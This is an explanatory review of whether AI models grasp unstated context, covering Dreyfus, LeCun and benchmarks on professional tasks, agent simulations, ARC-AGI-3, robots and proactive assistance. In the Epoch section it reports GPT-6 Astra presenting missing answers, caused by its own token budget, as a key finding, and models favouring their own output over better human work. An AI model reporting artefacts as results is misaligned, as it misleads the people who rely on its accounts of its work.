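Text unrelated to cars can also change a model's answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in 100 of 100 trials after a short set of reasoning instructions. With the same instructions inside a long prompt from a commercial product, it said "drive" in six of 20 trials with one version and none of 20 with another. Since the model answered correctly with the short instructions alone, missing knowledge about car washes doesn't explain its failures with the long prompt.

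None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026, and the question is now so well known that it may be in newer models' training data. The results up to July show that language models can infer unstated constraints, since the best ones usually did, though unevenly. However, a one-line puzzle is far easier than a week of real work or a task in changing surroundings or a physical room.

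### Dreyfus and the unspoken background

Some critics expected failures like these long before language models existed, and thought them unavoidable. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus argued that people rarely have to search for the relevant facts, because they act against a background of habits, bodily skills and concerns that makes some things stand out. This background isn't a collection of facts. Most people know how close to stand to a colleague, but anyone who tries to write that down as a rule will need more rules about when it applies, and then rules for applying those. Dreyfus concluded that no digital computer can understand a situation as people do, because digital computers work only with explicit facts and rules.

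The car-wash question supports the claim that ordinary understanding rests on an unspoken background. The best reply is that many jobs need only a little of this background. A program that looks for duplicate invoices has to recognise a duplicate, but it doesn't need to know how close people stand to one another. How much background a job requires is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between checking invoices and visiting a client.

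Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody can write the background down in full, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to do so. People leave traces of their habits and concerns in nearly everything they write. Whether those traces are enough is again an empirical question. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters on the paired questions, which suggests that models can learn a good deal of the background this way. The models' trouble with objects that must be present suggests that they learn the most obvious facts less well, perhaps because people seldom write them down.

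The premise about explicit rules is now the weakest. It described the AI programs of 1972 fairly, but nobody gives a language model rules about how far to stand from someone. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, treats neural networks as a serious alternative but argues that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared much of their make-up, including needs and a humanlike body. One can reply that a carer who has never used a wheelchair can learn what a broken lift means to someone who does. The brothers could answer that the carer also has a human body and knows how it feels to tire on the stairs. The premise about shared make-up is also empirical, and each ability that a system without a body acquires counts against it.

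No experiment can settle one version of the argument, because it is about what the word "understand" means. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". If understanding a situation requires having something at stake in it, then an assistant with nothing at stake would not understand the situation even if it chose the right room every time for ten years. This leaves open whether the assistant will choose the right room, which is what Endsley's levels are about and what the office manager wants to know.

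### LeCun and the missing world model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's neural networks, has a narrower objection. He expects machines to understand the world eventually but doubts that language models are the way to get there. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he wrote while chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes a system built around a world model, a component that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state, or sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. An assistant of this kind would simulate booking the boardroom, predict that this would leave a guest upstairs without a lift at three o'clock, and try another room.

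LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract description of the world that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. This is also a proposed approach to the wider frame problem, because training would determine what the description leaves out.

The case against language models then needs three claims: that foresight requires a world model, that a system must learn one mostly by observing and acting, and that learning to predict text doesn't produce one. The first claim is true almost by definition if a world model is anything that predicts the consequences of actions, but it becomes empirical and much less certain if the world model has to be a separate component. A language model might predict consequences within the same computation that produces its words, or write them out step by step before it answers.

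In talks, LeCun has supported the claim about observation with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. An obvious objection is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to the second before, while a page of text can hold a conclusion that took people centuries to reach. LeCun answers that a learner can use this repetition, because regular patterns make prediction possible. Many current models also train on images, so an argument against learning from text alone only partly applies to them.

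LeCun has supported the third claim with an argument about accumulating errors. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer permanently off course. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are independent and permanent is empirical and looks false for today's agents, which can run their own programs, read the error messages and fix their mistakes.

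Direct evidence on whether predicting text can produce a world model is mixed. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found the state of the board encoded inside the network, and when they altered that encoding, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by contrast, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on records of taxi journeys. It gave valid directions through Manhattan nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and its directions became much less reliable when the researchers forced detours.

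## Tests of context: incomplete briefs, changing surroundings and physical settings

The car-wash question includes everything needed to answer it except common knowledge. At work, a necessary fact may be in one of many attachments, arrive by message after the job has begun, or be visible only to someone in the room. Researchers have tested models under each of these conditions, and the results vary widely. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a set of games whose goals the player has to discover. In October, the same model met only 65% of the requirements on ordinary staff work at a research group.

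### Briefs with the context taken out

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from work they had done. A model receives a request, often with reference files, and must produce a finished piece of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one task in which the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment maker. It must prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a supplied price list and World Health Organization standards that it has to find on the web.

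Experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from the model and a human expert. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of seven models, and its work was rated as good as the human expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts supply the full context, whereas in real life it often takes effort to find out what the task is. They therefore cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average and had human experts grade GPT-5's attempts. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context for itself. The researchers used an earlier version of the task set, so these win rates can't be compared with the headline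 figures.

In effect, the full brief is the oracle run and the short brief is the ordinary one. But the three cuts removed different kinds of information. A model that isn't told the sales figures are on the fourth sheet of a workbook can still find them there, and if it doesn't, it has failed at perception, the first of Endsley's levels. If the brief omits the approach, an experienced professional can usually supply it from memory. But if nobody mentions that the client wanted two pages, the model can't infer that limit, however well it understands the task. It would have to ask, which GDPval doesn't allow because each task is a single request with a single reply. The experiment made all three cuts together, so it doesn't show how much each one affected performance.

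The result also doesn't show that GPT-5 relies on a detailed brief more than people do. Patwardhan and colleagues report no human attempts at the short versions, and an expert who had never met the client would presumably have done worse on them too. An employee of five years might hardly notice the missing detail, but that is because the employee remembers earlier jobs.

Models also failed when the brief was complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently ignored the reference data they were given. GPT-5's most common fault was poor formatting, and over half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. It could view its pages as images but did so in only 15% of cases. After the researchers told it to check, it did so in 97% of cases and the squares disappeared.

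Newer models do much better with full briefs. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, lists 2026 scores for five models. They score between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public tasks, and between 57.8% and 65.3% on Mercor's own extension of the test, which consists of held-out tasks. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the held-out ones, so familiarity with the test probably accounts for part of the public scores. The held-out tasks may also be harder. The rise since 2025 is still large, but none of these scores measures how well a model works from an incomplete brief.

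### A research group's own work

Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work comes closer to that. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) chose tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Graders then check the results by hand against a list of what they would require from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

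In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and every piece of work at that level would have been sent back if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

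In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could generate, too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This was a failure of comprehension, because Astra had chosen the budget itself and had the empty answers in front of it but didn't connect the two. A junior researcher could make the same mistake, but most would become suspicious when a fifth of the results came back blank.

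The graders' other complaints are more about judgement. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while a human designer's was clean and simple. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference matters a lot when an agent works alone, because an agent that can't tell which of two charts is better has no reason to redo the worse one.

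The trial has no measured human baseline. Its standard is what Epoch expects of its employees, who know the house style and each project's purpose. A capable outsider might also score below 100% in the first week. The tasks also come from one organisation with particular tastes, but the examples of earlier work were meant to convey those tastes, and a new designer would be expected to learn from them.

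Some of the gap has closed during 2026. In February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. By Epoch AI's account, the choice of tasks was heavily biased towards Ho's own work. By October, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points between versions while OpenAI's gained nothing. The remaining gap is mostly in open-ended work, where nobody has specified what a good result would be.

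### Events that happen while the agent works

In both of these tests, the surroundings don't change while the model is working. Researchers at Meta built Gaia2, introduced in *ARE* (2025), to test agents in surroundings that do. The agent works inside a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. Each of the 1,120 scenarios starts with a user's request and continues with events that the agent doesn't control, such as a friend replying or a driver cancelling.

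In *Gaia2* (2026), time passes even while the model is generating text, so other things may have happened by the time a slow agent responds. Many simulations are easier in this respect. In VendingBench, where an agent runs a vending business, time moves only when the agent acts, so it can think for as long as it likes without missing anything. New events arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

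Gaia2 also has a notification setting that determines which events the simulation puts into the agent's context. The agent has to look for the rest itself. Testers can compare an agent that receives the friend's reply with one that has to open the inbox, to tell whether an agent failed to check for the reply or failed to act on it.

The scores below are the percentages of scenarios that three models completed in the 2025 tests. GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting.

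| Kind of scenario | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Combine facts from several apps to answer a question | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Execution | Carry out a series of changes in the right order | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
| Ambiguity | Ask the user when a request clashes with the calendar | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 |
| Adaptation | Change a booking after a friend suggests another time | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
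| Timing | Order a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |

All three models were best at finding things and had far more trouble when a scenario depended on an event or a deadline. Some failures on the adaptation scenarios were not failures to adapt, however. GPT-5 failed about 60% of these scenarios, but it also failed about 31% of the execution scenarios, where nothing unexpected happened. Roughly half of its adaptation failures might therefore have come from the ordinary difficulty of a long task. Sonnet 4's score dropped less from execution to adaptation, and its adaptation score was close to GPT-5's. Gaia2's results table includes no human scores, so it shows where models are weak relative to their own performance on other tasks, but not how far they fall short of a human assistant.

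Slowness explains much of GPT-5's zero on timing. The model often understood what to do but acted too late, because at the high setting it reasons at length before each action while the simulated clock runs. Scores rose substantially when the researchers ran the timing scenarios with generation taking no simulated time.

One can still call this a failure of projection, the third kind of situational understanding. A person who has three minutes to order a taxi doesn't spend four minutes deciding how to do it. Projection includes estimating how long one's own work will take, which is hard for a language model because its only sense of elapsed time comes from the timestamps that the harness supplies. A faster model would miss fewer deadlines even if it were no better at estimating how long its work would take.

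Models have become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That should help with Gaia2's deadlines, though a scenario with a three-minute limit needs a much faster response than either model's time on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have been replaced, and their scores show what models could do in autumn 2025.

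### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) never gives the player an objective or instructions, whereas the user of Gaia2's simulated phone tells the agent what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, built it as a set of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Pressing a button might move a block, rotate a shape or do nothing visible. The player has to find out how the game works and what counts as winning, and later levels add complications.

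The paper divides the skill into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Modelling means learning a world model of the game, roughly in LeCun's sense. Goal-setting means identifying a desirable future state without being told what it is.

The test scores efficiency as well as success, which penalises a program that simply tries everything. If a human reference player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a maximum. A model that needs 40 actions where the person needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%.

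A preview in 2025 made the reason for the penalty clear. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, entered a program that used no training and no language model. It divided each screen into objects, tried the most conspicuous ones first and kept a map of the states it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. When it had nothing new to try in its current state, it went back to one with untested actions. Without any understanding of the games, the program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, took third place on the private leaderboard and did much better than agents built on leading language models. Its success suggests that the language models of the time were losing track of what they had already tried, and that a player can win many levels without understanding them.

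When the full version appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored below 1%. Because of the squared formula, a model with a score that low could still have solved some environments, but only by taking many more actions than a person.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the new model. This is the clearest case of a gap in situational understanding closing, and it happened within one year. Some of the gain may have come from the software around the model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, points out that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. Without such an adapter, a model may work out on move 12 that the red block is a key and have to work it out again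 on move 13. Even with the adapter, the model still had to discover what the red block was for.

The result weakens the case for the second premise, that current systems understand real situations poorly. Critics can no longer cite ARC-AGI-3, as they could in March, as proof that models can't cope with a setting nobody has explained to them. They can still reply that the games are a very unusual setting. The whole world is on the screen, an action shows its effect at once and a wrong move does little harm. The games also deliberately avoid language and most knowledge of the world. An account manager can't find out what a client wants by sending ten different quotes to see what happens. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team sees the score as a real step change in interactive reasoning but not as proof of general intelligence.

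GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment at Epoch supports the critic here. Astra can discover the hidden rules of a game, but it overlooked the token budget it had set itself. The game forces players to test their beliefs, because a false belief leads to a lost level. Nothing in the pilot experiment forced Astra to test its belief about the blank answers, and it didn't do so unprompted.

Scores alone can't show whether Astra and a person win in the same way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects recordings of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3 games, since earlier releases of human play contained only the moves. Researchers can now compare the recordings with public records of models' reasoning to see when each player forms an idea of the goal.

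### A robot with butter to deliver

In a physical setting, even finding out what is going on takes effort. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in real-world jobs. In the most advanced robots, a language model does the high-level reasoning and a second model turns its decisions into movements. To test only the high-level reasoning, the researchers put language models in control of a simple wheeled robot with a camera and had them carry out the parts of an errand in which the robot brings someone the butter.

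The robot had to find the delivered packages and work out from their labels which one was likely to contain butter. When it reached the user's expected location, it had to notice that the user had left and ask where to go. After bringing the butter, it had to wait until the user had taken it. None of this requires dexterity. The best model scored 40%, compared with an average of 95% for people.

The models had most trouble with routes of several steps and with social understanding. The empty spot shows why these failures are hard to classify. One photograph would have shown that nobody was there, so a model that never takes it has failed at perception. But the model probably didn't take it because it didn't consider that people move about, which is a failure of comprehension. Driving off before the user has taken the butter is a failure of projection, since the model doesn't foresee that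 the user will be left without any.

Sharrock and colleagues also tested models with extra training for physical reasoning, and the training didn't improve their scores. This is weak evidence against the hope that examples from the physical world will supply the background that text lacks, because it covers only one kind of training in 2025. All the models are now more than a year old, and given the progress on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, 40% may no longer be the best score.

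### Knowing when a step is finished

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, examines physical tasks done by people rather than a robot. It uses recordings of people wearing headsets and following an assistant's spoken instructions, for example to make a mocktail or replace a computer's hard drive. The assistant waited until the person said something like "next step" before giving the next instruction. The researchers asked whether a model could tell from the recording when a step was complete, as a human instructor usually can, so that an assistant could continue without waiting for the person to speak.

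For each of 1,179 steps, the researchers marked the period when the objects were in the correct final state. The models never dealt with live users. In most of the tests, a program queried the model once a second about whether the person had probably finished, and treated the first "yes" as the moment to move on. A "yes" outside the marked period counted as a false alarm. For a "yes" inside it, the researchers calculated how much of the possible time saving the model had achieved. Suppose a person completes a step and asks for the next one ten seconds later. If the model's first "yes" comes 1.5 seconds after completion, it saves 8.5 of the ten seconds, or 85%.

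For comparison, the researchers used a timer with no view of the scene. It was set to the time an expert had taken for each step, with or without some extra seconds.

| Method | False alarms (% of steps) | Possible time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4, dialogue and camera image | 20.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4, the same plus reading times | 22.3 | 26.0 |
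| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same plus reading times | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, dialogue and video | 47.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0 | 31.9 |

Few of the models' results beat the timer. The best balance came from letting Gemini estimate how many seconds the person still needed, wait that long and look again. But this method didn't help every model. GPT-5.4 raised false alarms on 32.3% of steps when using it, and GPT-5.1 did so on 48.8%.

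A model can do well in a standard test and still be a nuisance in use. Gemini with video had the highest accuracy, 82.6%, when the researchers scored each answer separately, but it also had nearly the highest rate of false alarms. This is because errors add up over a step, as in LeCun's calculation for long answers, and a single wrong "yes" is enough to send the person on to the next step with the screws still loose. If a model answers once a second and wrongly says "yes" 2% of the time, and the person needs 20 seconds to finish, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%, assuming independent errors.

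GPT-5.4's results are also a small example of a model not using information it had. The reading times showed when the person was looking at the written instructions, and someone who is still reading has probably not finished. When the reading times were added, GPT-5.4 raised slightly more false alarms and saved less time, while Gemini saved more time with about as many false alarms.

The false-alarm figures are probably somewhat harsh. If the instruction named a Boston shaker and the person used a different kind, the researchers counted that step, and every later step that depended on it, as never correctly finished, even if the drink was fine. A model that accepted the drink would get no credit. The annotators could also look ahead in the recording to decide when a step had ended, which neither a model nor a human instructor can do in real time. Testing how well people judge the same moments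 would show how much this matters.

### Sorting the failures

Most of these tests score only what the model did, so the Endsley levels in the table are inferred from the reported faults. The middle column shows whether the model had the information or could have got it.

| Failure | Was the information available? | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 gets the format wrong when the brief omits it | No, except by asking | None, the information is missing |
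| GPT-5 doesn't find data when the brief omits its location | Yes, in the files | Perception |
| GPT-5 hands in PDFs with black squares | Yes, by viewing the pages | Perception |
| GPT-6 Astra treats blank answers as a finding | Yes, in its own settings | Comprehension |
| Fable 5.1 overloads a chart despite style examples | Yes, in the examples | Comprehension |
| GPT-5 orders the taxi too late | Partly, since it can't measure its own delay | Projection |
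| A robot leaves before the user takes the butter | Yes, by looking | Projection |
| GPT-5.4 announces the next step too early | Partly, in a sometimes blurred image | Perception or comprehension |

Missing information was the whole problem in only one row. In most of the others, the model had the relevant fact or could have found it by looking once more, so a larger context window or access to more apps would not have helped much. Routine checking would have helped in several, as it did with the black squares. It would have helped less with the overloaded chart, because a model biased toward its own work can check the chart and still approve it.

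The gap has narrowed most where the setting gives quick, clear feedback. It has closed on ARC-AGI-3, and with full professional briefs the best models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2025. Epoch's tasks give little such feedback. The best model now meets 82% of their requirements, up from 65%, but has yet to complete a single task to the standard. The published results for shortened briefs, Gaia2 and Butter-Bench come from models of 2025, and those for the headset study from models of early 2026, so they can't show whether the newest models have caught up there too.

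## Noticing needs that nobody has stated

Nearly all of these tests begin with a request, or at least a game to win. An assistant that books the wrong room has still been told to book one. A need is harder to notice when the user hasn't mentioned it. A latent need is something the user hasn't asked for but would want done, and that an attentive person could infer from the context. The failing payroll script created a latent need, since the administrator would certainly have wanted to know about it.

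The definition requires both that the user has a need and that the agent can infer it. A user whose train is about to be cancelled has a need, but an agent without access to train times can't infer it. Someone who let a magazine subscription lapse on purpose doesn't need to renew it, even if the lapse looks like an oversight.

### Loading the car

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has spent several messages preparing an installation for an event. The user signs off by saying that the paperwork is final and will go out tonight, but that loading the hatchback will have to wait until after work tomorrow, during rush hour. One model wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord go in last and come out first. Both replies are fluent and friendly, but only the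 second helps the user with loading the car.

Harfi and colleagues call a reply proactive if it addresses a need that the conversation implies but doesn't state. If the user had asked how to pack the car, the same advice would be a good answer but not a proactive one, and a model can follow instructions very well without ever going beyond them. "Let me know if you need anything" doesn't count because it would fit any conversation and leaves the user to work out what to ask for. Asking for a detail that the user has already given doesn't count either.

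A single good suggestion can't show whether a model noticed a need or made a lucky guess. One of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 8B, told a traveller to check the weather forecast and consider buying insurance. Some travellers would find that useful, but nothing in the conversation had prompted it, and Harfi and colleagues treat it as a failure. To tell the difference, testers can require the suggestion to build on a particular clue, or they can count how many of a model's offers the user didn't need.

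### Offers to accept or reject

Lu and colleagues took the counting approach, with their trained judge accepting or rejecting each task that an agent predicted. They tested models on 233 events from real computer use. GPT-4o nearly always offered help when the user needed it, but 51.85% of its offers were false alarms. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 64.73%. When a user opened a code editor and did nothing else, it offered a quick-start guide. (Training smaller models on accepted and rejected suggestions brought them to about GPT-4o's level.)

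In another test, GPT-4o could make up to three suggestions at once, and it succeeded if the judge accepted any of them. Its false-alarm rate fell to 36.44%. A model can improve its score this way without noticing more needs, because three guesses are more likely than one to include a welcome suggestion. The models tested date from 2024, but the same problem affects any test that scores acceptance and any product that shows users a list of suggestions.

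### One problem in eighty documents

An agent that looks only at the latest events on a screen will miss a deadline that passed last week. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models could find a problem in a user's files. Its test, PROBE, has 1,000 synthetic workplaces. For each one, GPT-4.1 used real LinkedIn profiles to create a user with colleagues, priorities and recurring difficulties, and then wrote the user's emails, calendar entries and documents. An average workplace has 79 of these files, totalling about 107,600 tokens. They contain one "bottleneck", a problem that is very important to the user and that the user can act on. The clues are often spread over several files, and the other files are distractors of similar length and professional relevance.

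In one case the user is a manager in a corporate finance team who needs a valuation report for a review on Monday. The report depends on data from an outside firm, which delivered it in the wrong file format. The manager asked the IT department to convert the data three days ago and has had no reply. Late replies from IT and awkward file formats are routine, but together they mean that the report may not be ready by Monday.

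The model receives all the documents and a list of about 25 possible actions. It has to list the relevant documents, describe the problem, choose an action and fill in its details. In the finance case, the best action is presumably to escalate the support ticket, which requires the ticket number, a reason and a date by which the manager needs an answer. The list also contains plausible distractions, such as chasing the central finance team for other data.

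Pasternak and colleagues scored the three steps separately. They gave search an F1 score, which penalises both retrieving irrelevant documents and missing relevant ones. For identification, an LLM judge gave 1 if every detail was right, 0.5 if only minor details were wrong and 0 if an essential detail was wrong or missing. For resolution, the wrong action scored 0, and the judge marked the details of a correct action on a similar scale.

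| | Search (F1) | Identification | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Pasternak and colleagues describe the top resolution score as 40% success. GPT-5 may have fully solved fewer than 40% of the cases, because the score includes half marks for partial solutions. For example, a model that fully solved 30% of the cases and partly solved another 20% would also score 0.40.

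GPT-4.1 mini listed few of the right documents but described the problem as well as GPT-5 did. Pasternak and colleagues suspect that some models reach the right description for the wrong reasons. The set-up offers hints, since the user's profile lists typical difficulties and one of the 25 actions must fit the problem. Alternatively, the model may have read the documents, which were all in its context window, but been bad at listing them. Either way, its description was often not good enough to act on, and its resolution score was half of GPT-5's.

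Models seem to find it harder to identify the problem than to choose the remedy. In five of the models, 65% to 85% of failed identifications had the wrong root cause, and 47% to 78% had the wrong person. When a model identified the problem but still made an error in its action, it chose the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. Far more often, it left out a critical detail or got one wrong.

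It is unclear how well people would do. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or computer science attempted 25 cases each and averaged 0.71 on identification and 0.67 on resolution. But 100,000 tokens was too much for them to read, so the researchers removed the distractors and summarised the relevant documents, which left about 1,000 tokens. In effect, this compares people on the oracle run with models on the ordinary one. The annotators' identification scores also varied widely, from 0.46 to 0.86. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the material. That is plausible, but running the models on the short versions too would be a much better test.

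PROBE also leaves out part of what makes a need latent. It requires the model to report a problem, which reveals that there is one to find. A real assistant would have to decide to look, and on most days it should find nothing. Every task contains a problem, so PROBE can't measure false alarms either. All the models in the table date from 2025 and have since been replaced.

### Details dropped in conversation

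ProactBench places its clues in a conversation rather than in documents. In one scenario, a shop employee asks for help turning eight weeks of cash and waste figures into a one-page summary. The employee later mentions that they have a short meeting with the store manager next Wednesday, and that the figures cover several shifts when they fixed problems at the till without calling a manager. The employee's unstated goal is to ask for more responsibility at that meeting. An assistant that only summarises the figures fulfils the request but misses this goal.

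Harfi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan each conversation and, in a separate role, play the user in one of 24 styles, which range from terse to chatty and from accommodating to hostile. The planner releases at most one main clue per message. It also decides in advance which replies to score, and writes the criteria for each before the assistant answers. The assistant sees only the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the assistant while the researchers created the 198 dialogues. To test another model, they keep the dialogue fixed and replace only the replies at the 624 scored turns, so every model faces the same situations. This means that if a model would have raised the meeting at the start, the test doesn't show how the conversation would have changed.

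The scored turns are of three kinds:

- Early in the conversation, the model has to infer a need from a single detail. A user who is assembling documents for a design review mentions that the coordinator is away this week, which implies that nobody is looking after the drainage plans and that the schedule is at risk.
- In the middle, it has to combine details. A user who is about to leave on a two-night trip worries about wasting some ripe tomatoes, and a good reply works out that they won't last until the user gets back.
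- At the end, the user says that the task is finished, and the model has to add something useful that builds on an earlier detail, as in the car-loading example.

The table shows the percentage of turns that six of the 16 models passed.

| | Early inference | Combining details | After the task seems finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 17.0 |
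| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 |

The best models of spring 2026 picked up an implied need in roughly seven out of ten early turns, about twice as often as GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The results in the first two columns are hard to reconcile with the claim that current models only deal with the literal request. The top five scores in the first column are too close to rank those models.

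Scores in the last column are much lower even though the criteria are more lenient. In the scored version of the car-loading dialogue, the user writes that the packet is final and that they will load the hatchback after work. GPT-5.5 passed with a reply that listed equipment to bring, from the projector's power cable to a backup copy on a USB stick, and suggested packing the car that night. Qwen3.5-397B failed with a reply that praised the plan, said the tripod would fit perfectly in the hatchback and wished the user luck. The model hadn't lost track of the hatchback, since its reply mentions it, but it didn't use that detail for anything.

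For 15 of the 16 models, Harfi and colleagues found no clear sign that success at the end of a conversation depended on how long ago the user had mentioned the relevant detail, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the failures. Of 1,079 failures by eight of the models, 44% were pleasant sign-offs without content and 45% repeated work the user had just accepted. General ability explains less of this skill than of the others. Across the 16 models, scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding had an average correlation of 0.80 with early inference and 0.86 with combining details, but only 0.51 with the turns after the task seemed finished. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on one of the coding tests but passed only a fifth as many of these turns.

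One objection is that a polite goodbye is often the right reply to a goodbye. Someone who has set up ten exhibitions may not want a packing list. Every scored turn rewards an addition, so a model that also makes unwanted additions would lose no points for them.

Harfi and colleagues tried to answer this with a preference study. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for turns at the end of the conversation and had it write new replies. Eight raters compared these with the model's ordinary replies without knowing which was which. They preferred the new replies in 80% of the 144 comparisons where they had a preference, and in 70% even when the ordinary reply had already passed.

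This is decent evidence that good suggestions are welcome at such moments, but it has limits. The raters had to say which reply was "more helpful and proactive", which encouraged them to favour the one with more suggestions. They were also reading a stranger's conversation and did not need the help themselves. The study covers only one model, and that model was given criteria for what a good addition would do. The result therefore supports the criteria more than it supports unprompted suggestions from a model that has to find the need by itself.

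### Records of real work

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from real users, unlike PROBE and ProactBench, whose users are invented. Volunteers, mostly students, let a program take a screenshot of their computers every second for more than 500 hours in total. After filtering out sensitive material, the researchers had 28,528 events, such as a period of work in one application. The volunteer was using an AI model in about a quarter of these events.

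In the test, a model looks at the previous five minutes of a volunteer's activity and predicts whether the volunteer is about to turn to an AI model for help and, if so, what for. Tang and colleagues check the prediction against what the volunteer did next, so nobody has to imagine whether help would have been welcome. They chose moments when the volunteer didn't seek help that resembled the moments when the volunteer did, so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising an idle screen.

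Without extra training or a long-term memory, the most accurate model, DeepSeek V3.2, got the timing right in 64.4% of cases, while tossing a coin would give 50%. The published scores imply that the user sought help in about half of the test cases, so a program that always predicted a request would have an F1 score of about 67%. The highest F1 score was 71.3%, only about four points higher.

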